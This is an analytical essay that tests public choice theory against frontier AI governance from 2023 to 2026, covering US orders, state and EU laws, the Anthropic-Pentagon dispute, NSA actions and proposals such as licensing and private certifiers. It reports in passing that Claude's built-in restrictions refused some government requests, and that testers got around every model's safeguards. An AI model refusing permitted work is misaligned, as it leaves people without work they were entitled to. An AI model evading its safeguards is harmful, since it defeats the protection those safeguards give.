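Since 2023, governments have issued and revoked AI orders, passed laws, held up releases and blacklisted a company, which is enough to test public choice theory too. Applied to frontier AI, it gives four predictions:

- Governments act after a visible shock, because voters notice disasters more than prevention.
- Rules change when power changes hands, because politicians make them to please their own supporters.
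- Large companies get privileged access to officials, because they have the most at stake and know the most.
- Agencies put their own power before public safety, because officials gain from wider powers and rarely suffer for a distant catastrophe.

The test follows the same rules as for the companies.

### Washington reverses itself twice

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. No AI disaster had happened, but ChatGPT had made the technology famous, and hundreds of scientists and executives had warned that May of the risk of human extinction from AI. One of Biden's aides said that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI had added to the president's worries.

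The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after less than 15 months. The second prediction fits this reversal but not the next one, which came under the same president. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought back government review in a voluntary form. He asked companies to share new frontier models with the government for up to 30 days before a wider release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). He also asked them to work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access, and told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

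A shock explains this reversal better than an election does. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually capable at hacking, on 7 April, eight weeks before the order. But Mythos had already helped to inspire an earlier draft, which Trump backed away from, so the shock made action possible but not certain.

Shocks are also so common in AI that one will often precede a government action by chance. Suppose widely reported shocks occur at random, once every three months on average. The chance of at least one in the three months before any given order is then about 63%, even if shocks have no influence on officials. If the chance would be 90% under the theory, someone who starts out 50% confident in the theory should be only about 59% confident after seeing an order follow a shock.

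The content of the response is more telling. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework that came out of the order as a way to test models' hacking abilities, the danger that Mythos had made vivid. Officials finished the framework in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems. Those break-ins probably didn't prompt it, because the June order had started the work before most of them became public.

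### State and European laws

| Measure | Main duties for frontier developers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Report large training runs and test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors | The governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect some whistleblowers | The governor signed it in September 2025 |
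| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | The governor signed it in December 2025, after weakening it |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties for frontier models began in August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| Trump's order, 2026 | None, but the government asks for up to 30 days of access before release | Officials finished the framework in August 2026 and kept it secret |

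None of the three state bills followed an AI disaster. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 despite opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That objection is reasonable, but it would normally be a reason to widen a bill. After failing to stop the bill in the legislature, the industry needed to persuade only the governor, which fits Olson's theory of concentrated interests.

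Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which is also aimed at the largest developers. It has no shutdown requirement or compulsory audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would cost the same company $1.5 billion.

Something similar happened in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million before signing. In both states, the companies failed to prevent a law but got much of what they wanted on its strictness. This fits a theory of weak capture well, but not one of strong capture, which would have predicted no law at all.

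In Europe, France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to replace binding rules for the most capable models with codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The attempt failed. The code explaining how to follow the binding rules was due in May 2025 and came out that July. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months, to December 2027. Companies had lobbied for a delay, but the technical standards they needed to comply also weren't ready.

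### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. AI companies wanted this, and one national rule would have spared them fifty different state rules. But the House offered none in exchange, and on 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December.

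Trump then tried to do part of this by executive order. On 11 December 2025 he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to look at withholding some broadband money from states with laws it considered burdensome. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later.

The industry's defeat in the Senate counts against the view that concentrated interests usually win. Public choice theory can still explain part of it. Many Republican governors opposed the ban, and they had a selfish reason to, since it would have reduced their power. Politicians protecting their own power can preserve a safety law without caring much about safety. Buchanan would have seen this as an argument for dividing power among several governments, because an industry then has to persuade all of them.

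### A framework that few people have read

Officials finished the framework for testing frontier models on 1 August 2026. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, and said the White House would discuss the framework with industry partners the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

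Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reports that officials previewed the rules to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the rules. Conner noted that in mid-October outsiders still did not know which models the rules covered or whether companies that followed them could also share their models with foreign governments.

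Keeping some of this secret is defensible because a published list of hacking tests would help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. But that doesn't explain why officials would hide which models need testing or who has read the rules. A start-up can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know whether the review applies to it.

Seeing the rules early is worth money. Suppose a small developer expects $10 million a month in sales and has to redo a month of testing because it guessed the requirements wrongly. It loses $10 million in sales and falls a month behind its rivals, while a company that saw the framework in August loses nothing. The third prediction is correct in this case, even if officials didn't intend to favour anyone. They talked to the companies whose models worried them most, which are also the largest.

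Like the framework, some of the government's vetting of AI models is outside public view. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

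These refusals fit public choice theory less well than the secrecy does. A politician who cared only about votes would either allow the models' release to please the companies or block it publicly to take the credit, since blocking a model in secret earns no votes. Officials may have thought the models were dangerous. But voters can't tell whether officials blocked the right models, and a company that gets a favourable decision has good reason to keep quiet about it.

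### "All lawful uses"

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the most important test of the fourth prediction. Most of the facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out what neither side disputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military uses including foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance with these limits in place, after 18 months of vetting.

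That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

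The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to force it to supply Claude without limits. These threats contradicted each other, since declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk implied that it was too dangerous to use, while forcing it to supply Claude implied that the government needed it.

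Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations, emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

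The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15% of what Anthropic was earning by the third quarter of 2026, so losing it would hardly have hurt the company. The wider ban was a much bigger threat because many of Anthropic's customers also supply the military. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument was that an elected government should decide, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, the Pentagon was defending the principle that the law, rather than a supplier's contract, should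 limit the armed forces.

It also had practical worries. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military was using Claude in an operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

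These are serious points. An army should not have to consult a supplier during a battle. A company that can decide which wars its product may fight has a good deal of unelected power, and a less scrupulous company could misuse it. But "all lawful uses" is a weak limit where the law has not kept up with the technology, and the people who would decide what is lawful are often the ones the limit is meant to restrain. If the Pentagon had no plans for the two uses, it would have lost little by giving them up.

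The Pentagon could also have easily switched suppliers if it disliked the terms, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another company. *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observes that the Pentagon chose a rarely used law over the ordinary ways of ending a contract.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

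On 27 August Judge Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, based mostly on the fear that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. The evidence showed that once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or see what officials ask it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model of its kind, and officials had continued working with Anthropic on Mythos despite their stated fear of sabotage. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

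The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the other designation. That designation was made under a government procurement law, according to the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the challenge. MeriTalk reported that they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war.

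On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges also decided that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because the company supports AI regulation. Judge Gregory Katsas feared AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

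Together, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but block Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government's lawyers had already backed away from that order by telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley notes in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

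In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

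The courts disagree about the government's motive, so whether it retaliated remains unsettled. The demand for control is weak evidence for public choice theory, since a government that cared only about safety might also refuse to let a supplier limit its weapons. The scale of the punishment is better evidence. Banning Claude from the Treasury and the housing finance agency did nothing for soldiers, but it showed other companies how they might be treated if they refused. A company that expects such treatment has less reason to set limits on how governments use its models, including limits that protect the public.

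### Britain builds a tester

The UK AI Security Institute is a counterexample to the pessimistic view that officials know too little. The government founded it in November 2023, after initially committing £100 million, and hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Labour government that replaced the Conservatives in 2024 kept the institute, renamed it and focused it more on security. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models and had found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. However, one model's protection against biological misuse took about 40 times as long to defeat as that of a model released six months earlier.

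Public choice theory predicts that a public body like this will be slow, badly informed or too close to industry. The institute may still be too close to industry, because many of its staff came from AI companies and may return to them. It also depends on companies' goodwill for access and cannot stop a release. That lack of power may partly explain why it works so well, since companies have little reason to capture a tester that can't block a $20 billion launch. Its record shows that a government can learn enough to judge frontier models, but not that it is willing to act on those judgements.

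The United States set up a similar institute at about the same time, and the Trump administration kept it, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. VandeHei nonetheless considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models thoroughly, which leaves much of the government's expertise in an agency that publishes very little.

### The request to pause cryptography research

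In the autumn of 2026, the NSA asked AI companies to stop a line of research before anyone had been harmed, which neither theory had led anyone to expect.

Encryption protects bank payments, medical records and military secrets with mathematical problems that are too hard to solve. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics and told the government. According to VandeHei, Google also reported faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. None of the companies had broken the encryption, but they thought enough computing power might plausibly break it.

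*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the agency wanted the two companies to halt the research, then confine it to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. One fear was that China would steal the results. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether every company had paused, but a Reuters story summarised in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) said that Anthropic had held back since October and Google since November, and that OpenAI had also paused.

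Anthropic and OpenAI responded in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect the newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They were also moving their own systems to the newer encryption by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks. They did not mention a pause, and warned that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

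Whether a pause helps depends on how close those adversaries are to finding an attack themselves. Suppose it takes two years to replace the weak encryption. If a rival state working alone would need three years to find an attack, its best chance is to steal one, and a pause that leaves nothing to steal could prevent the harm entirely. If the rival needs only one year, the pause prevents little and deprives defenders of the warning that more research would have given them.

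Fear of blame probably played some part in the request, and so did self-interest, because broken encryption would expose the government's own secrets. That gives the NSA a much larger stake in this danger than most agencies have in a worldwide catastrophe. The NSA is now considering restrictions that Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) calls sweeping, and these would also add to its power. Researchers doing sensitive work would need security clearances, commercial users would find it harder to look for weaknesses, and the NSA would see any important discovery first.

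That last proposal deserves suspicion, because an agency that breaks codes as well as protecting them can gain from a flaw nobody else knows about. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for about five years. After its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked in 2017, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. This time the agency publicly urged organisations on 2 December to change their encryption, sooner than even the companies had anticipated. It would hardly have told the world to stop relying on the mathematics containing the weaknesses if it had wanted only to keep them for its own use.

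### How the four predictions did

| Prediction | Score | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action follows visible shocks | Partly right | Trump's order followed Mythos, but states legislated and the NSA intervened without waiting for a disaster |
| Rules swing with elections | Right for presidential orders, mostly wrong elsewhere | Biden's order did not outlast his presidency, while Britain's institute survived a change of government and Trump reversed course between elections |
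| Large firms get privileged access | Right about access, half right about results | Selected companies saw the federal framework, but the industry could only weaken state laws and failed to get Congress to override them |
| Agencies put their own power before public safety | Largely right for the Pentagon, unproven for the NSA | Hegseth punished Anthropic far beyond the lost contract, whereas the NSA sought new powers but also warned the public |

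## What do the proposals for state ownership, licensing and private oversight assume?

The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 would each move only some of the four powers over frontier AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and OpenAI has discussed giving the federal government 5% of its shares. Some writers want the state to take over the companies entirely, or to fund a cautious developer of its own.

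Other proposals leave the companies in private hands. Under licensing, a company would need a regulator's permission for each release. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposes that a government authorise private certifiers. Winter and Bullock want governments to build expertise before regulating.

| Proposal | Builds and releases | Sets the standard of care | Inspects and stops | Bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
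| Sanders's 50% fund | Company | Board, half of it public | Board, if the release comes to a vote | Investors and the fund, then victims |
| 5% federal stake | Company | As now | As now | Investors, including the state, then victims |
| Full nationalisation | Government | Government | Government | Taxpayers and victims |
| Cautious public developer | Government for its own models, companies for theirs | Each for its own models | As now for companies, government for its own models | Taxpayers, investors and victims |
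| Licensing | Company, with permission | Regulator | Regulator | Company up to its assets, then victims |
| Ball's certifiers | Company | Certifier | Certifier inspects but can't stop a release | Victims of misuse; company for most other harm |
| Winter and Bullock's plan | Company | Company, in a published policy | Officials and auditors inspect, with no new power to stop | Company up to its assets, then victims |

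### Half the shares

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares in a public fund. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also wants the government to have equal representation on each company's board.

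The bill is meant to correct a market failure by giving a say to people who bear the risk. But with half the board's votes, public directors could only block decisions, and chief executives normally launch products without a board vote. The public directors could do little about a reckless release unless the law required the board to approve releases.

A better argument for the bill, which Sanders doesn't make, is that the fund would have little reason to want the leading companies to race, because it would own half of each. The diversified pension fund in the earlier example had a similar incentive.

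The fund is also meant to pay every American more than $1,000 a year, which would take about 5% of its value. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are not profitable. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares each year, and after ten years the public would own about 30% of each company instead of half.

The payments would also change what voters want. A safety rule that lowered the companies' value by 10% would cut each person's payment by about $100, and voters would notice that loss but rarely notice a disaster the rule had prevented. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, halved the yearly payment from the state's oil fund to help close a budget deficit. Two years later Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising to restore the full payment.

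### What does a state want from its shares?

OpenAI's offer is much smaller. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* values the stake at about $42.6 billion and reports that Sam Altman wanted every leading American AI company to contribute the same share. The talks were at an early stage in July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that a deal would probably need an act of Congress and would give the government a vested interest in deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

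The size of the government's stake can determine whether it approves a release. A government that counts only Americans' share of the harm would block the early release in the example above, because it weighs a $25 billion expected loss against the company's $20 billion gain. But officials may value a dollar in a public fund more than a dollar in private hands, since they can spend it or take credit for it. If they value it twice as much, they approve the release once the stake is above 25%, because the gain they count then exceeds $25 billion. A 5% stake raises that gain to only $21 billion, while a 50% stake raises it to $30 billion.

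The US government is supposed to base export licensing decisions on security, but it already has a financial reason to approve chip sales to China. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from those sales in exchange for export licences.

*Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, a Schneier on Security essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, opposes public shareholdings for this reason and suggests taxing data centres' energy use instead. It cites Norway, where dependence on oil companies has inhibited action on climate change. But much of Norway's oil money comes from a 78% tax on oil companies' profits, so taxes can make a government dependent too. Still, a tax gives the state no reason to favour one company, because the state collects it from whichever company succeeds, and officials can block a release without immediately reducing the value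 of the state's shares.

A government can stop a model's release without owning shares in the developer, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. It would still have that power if it owned a stake, but it would also have a reason not to use it.

OpenAI may see this as an advantage. News of the offer came six days after the company delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman first raised the idea in early 2025, so the delay can't have inspired it. But an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour. The offer is at least partly rent-seeking if the company expects better treatment in return.

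A golden share, which carries a veto instead of a claim on profits, would avoid the conflict. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the one U.S. Steel gave the White House to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel. It lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions. An AI version could let the government veto the release of frontier models. A president could also use it to punish a company for political reasons, so it would need published grounds for a veto and a quick appeal to a court.

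### Taking over the companies

The journalist Spencer Ackerman has called for outright nationalisation. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May 2026 for nationalising only parts of the industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) reports that they compare AI with nuclear technology, which states control because it can produce either power or weapons. They also fear that a few companies will turn their wealth into political power.

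Besides ending the race between a country's companies, nationalisation might make their models harder to steal. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) argues that companies may be unable to secure very powerful AI without government help. But a government could provide that help without owning the companies, as it does for defence contractors.

Nationalisation risks repeating the failure at Hanford, where the producer judged its own safety. Some supporters of public ownership share this concern. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warns that elites could keep control of AI even if the public owned it.

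Khanna objects to nationalisation partly because he expects a state laboratory to produce slower and less capable AI. In the race models, that would be an advantage if foreign rivals slowed down too, and a danger if they didn't. His other objection is harder to answer. Inspectors can guard uranium, but nationalising three companies would not contain the knowledge of how to build AI, which thousands of researchers already have, or the capable models, some of which anyone can download.

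Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and government stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation, and rejects both because they let officials decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support. He argues that markets reveal what works by letting many firms try different approaches. The talks over OpenAI's shares support his warning about favouritism.

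Thierer's argument about discovery, like Hayek's about prices, is weaker when the danger falls on people who aren't customers. He accepts broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations as better ways to address concerns about AI, so he objects less to state action than to state ownership.

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders support nationalisation in that case, arguing that publicly owned models could serve democratic values instead of profit. This is consistent with their earlier essay, because a state that owned the whole company would have no private shareholders to satisfy. However, investors would have less reason to avoid reckless AI companies if they expected a government to buy failing ones at a good price.

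### A cautious public developer

A state could instead enter the race with a public developer that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris (2026) says such a project would offer a safer path to AGI and could make private companies more careful. One likely reason is that a company has less to fear from losing to a developer that probably won't cause a catastrophe.

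Whether this works depends on how good the public developer is. If AGI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe when built by a private company and 2% when built by the public developer, and the public developer had a 30% chance of finishing first, the average risk would fall from 10% to 7.6%. Its entry might also make the companies hurry, since more competitors usually mean more speed in the same model. But the companies' risk would have to rise above 13.4% before the average exceeded the original 10%.

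If the public developer's chance of finishing first were only 5%, the companies' risk would have to rise only to about 10.4% to cancel the benefit. A weak public developer therefore does little good and can easily do harm. Schneier and Nathan Sanders praise Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions, for its transparency and respect for copyright, but they concede that it doesn't seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. To compete, a public developer would need computing power on the scale of Anthropic's $417 billion of lease commitments.

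A public developer would also have to stay cautious. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as careful alternatives to companies their founders distrusted, and both ended up racing. A public developer would depend on a legislature for money instead of investors, and the legislature might be more interested in beating China than in caution. A law could protect the developer by setting its budget many years ahead and giving an outside body the power to stop its work, so that the government wouldn't again be inspecting itself.

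### Permission before release

Licensing is meant to correct market failure by taking the final decision on a release away from the people who gain from it. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed part of such a system. Their bill would forbid companies to deploy advanced AI unless they took part in an Energy Department evaluation programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. At the minimum rate, a company that ignored the rule for three months would owe about $90 million, far less than the $20 billion from the early release. The department also promotes AI and runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has some of the conflicts of interest that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission.

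A full licence assumes that officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones. The table covers 100 planned releases, each worth $20 billion to society. Five of the models are dangerous, and nobody knows which. A skilled regulator catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones, while an inexperienced one catches 40% and wrongly blocks 20%. The figures show the expected net gain to society in billions of dollars, again assuming that a catastrophe costs $100 trillion.

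| Who can block a release | Each dangerous model carries a 0.1% risk | Each dangerous model carries a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,500 | −3,000 |
| An inexperienced regulator | 1,280 | −1,420 |
| A skilled regulator | 1,630 | 730 |
| Two skilled regulators, either of which can block | 1,523 | 1,343 |

An inexperienced regulator is much better than none when the risk is 1%, but worse than none when the risk is 0.1%, because the safe models it blocks are then worth more than the harm it prevents. People who agree about how competent officials are may therefore still disagree about licensing, only because they disagree about how dangerous the models are.

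The R Street Institute's article adds that review procedures and licences tend to preserve existing firms and eventually lead to regulated monopoly. Licensing rules can also cover the wrong models. As Winter and Bullock point out, California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the governor vetoed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, although this gives unelected officials more power.

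### Preparing before regulating

Winter and Bullock oppose a licence that requires companies to prove a model safe, because they think governments are bad at predicting technology and slow to repeal rules that don't work. Their plan, which they call "radical optionality", is to prepare now and regulate later if it proves necessary. They would start with:

- confidential reports to the government and public safety policies
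- independent audits of whether those policies are adequate and whether companies follow them
- protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if no law has been broken
- government testing of frontier models.

These measures would burden companies very little. The Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. In the table's terms, the plan would replace the inexperienced regulator with the skilled one before giving it the power to block releases. That is the right order if the risk is 0.1%. If the risk is 1%, every 100 releases that go ahead while officials are still learning cost society an expected $3 trillion, compared with $1.42 trillion if the inexperienced regulator could block releases.

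The plan also assumes that a legislature will act once the danger is clear. Public choice theory gives reasons to doubt this, especially if companies are richer by then and nobody has yet died. As a partial remedy, Winter and Bullock mention a rule that takes effect only when a specified condition is met. For example, Congress could authorize a regulator in advance to block releases once government testers find that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Legislators would then not have to vote during an emergency, when lobbying would be most intense.

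Winter and Bullock would let governments spend almost without limit on preparation, since even a 5% chance of helping would justify the expense. They may be right about the stakes, but Niskanen's budget-seeking officials would make the same argument. A future government could also use the resulting expertise for other purposes, such as surveillance or punishing a company it disliked.

### Private certifiers

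In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball tries to avoid a single government regulator, which he expects to be slow and easy for established interests to influence. A public commission would instead license several private certifiers, each with its own safety standards. AI companies could choose a certifier, which would audit them annually. In return, the companies could not be sued when customers misused their models to harm others. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and they would remain liable if, for instance, a model escaped during testing.

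Ball compares AI with the telephone network, whose owners don't pay when criminals use it for fraud. The comparison is imperfect because an AI company can often recognise and refuse a dangerous request, while a telephone company doesn't listen to calls.

Protecting AI companies from lawsuits has little effect on the largest catastrophes, for which no company could pay anyway. It matters more for a misuse disaster that costs $10 billion, which a large AI company could pay for in full and would try hard to prevent if it were liable. Ball suggests that legislators could remove the protection above a threshold such as $500 million of damage, which would keep companies liable for such disasters.

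The scheme's main danger is that certifiers will compete for customers by being lenient. Under Ball's safeguard, if the commission revokes a negligent certifier's licence, every company it certified loses its protection. This would give companies a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But if a lenient certifier saved a company $50 million a year, and revocation of the certifier's licence would cost the company $1 billion, the company would still choose that certifier unless the chance of revocation was above 5% a year.

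Credit-rating agencies are a good test of this safeguard. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and since the 1970s most borrowers have chosen and paid the agencies that rate them. American regulators officially recognised certain agencies and wrote their ratings into financial rules. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as competition grew, with a third agency, Fitch, winning business from Moody's and S&P, ratings of corporate debt became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

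Regulators could have withdrawn recognition from the large agencies after the 2008 financial crisis, but they didn't. In 2015 S&P agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle lawsuits, and regulators barred it for a year from rating one type of commercial mortgage security. In 2013 they barred Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, from issuing officially recognised ratings of governments and asset-backed securities for at least 18 months, because it had made false statements in its application. The large agencies were much harder to remove because so many investors depended on them.

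Ball's commission would face the same problem. If four of five frontier companies used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. The more companies a lenient certifier served, the less believable the threat to revoke its licence would be. AI certifiers would also be harder to judge than rating agencies. Borrowers default often enough to expose bad ratings, but a certifier that overlooked a catastrophic danger could have a perfect record until the catastrophe.

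Changing how certifiers are assigned and paid might help. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned environmental auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less. Ball's commission could assign certifiers in the same way. He wants companies to choose their certifiers so that certifiers will keep costs down and try new methods, but the commission could reward certifiers who do so by giving them more work.

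### When does dividing the powers help?

A second regulator with its own veto is valuable when dangerous models carry a high risk. In the licensing table, the second veto raises the expected gain from $730 billion to $1,343 billion if each dangerous model carries a 1% risk. If the risk is 0.1%, it lowers the gain from $1,630 billion to $1,523 billion, because the two regulators together block almost a fifth of the safe models.

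These figures assume that the regulators make independent mistakes and work as hard as they would alone. In practice, each may rely on the other. One careful inspector who catches 90% of dangerous models misses 10%, while two who relax and catch only 60% each miss 16% between them. Dividing oversight works best when each side gathers its own evidence and has something to lose if it misses a danger.

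Safety also benefits when the people who can stop a technology are not the ones who earn money from it. In 2004 Norway moved responsibility for offshore safety from the directorate that managed its oil resources to a new authority. The state still wanted oil revenue, but the officials responsible for safety no longer had to maximise production. Sanders's fund would be safer if the commission managed the shares and a separate regulator decided on releases.

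Dividing oversight makes it unclear who is responsible when several bodies take part in a decision but none has to make it. After a disaster under Ball's scheme, the company could blame the certifier that passed it, the certifier could point out that the commission had licensed its standards, and the commission could reply that it had no power to stop a release. A law could prevent this by making one body approve or refuse each frontier release and publish its reasons. Certifiers and testers could still advise that body, but it could not blame them for a decision the law required it to make.
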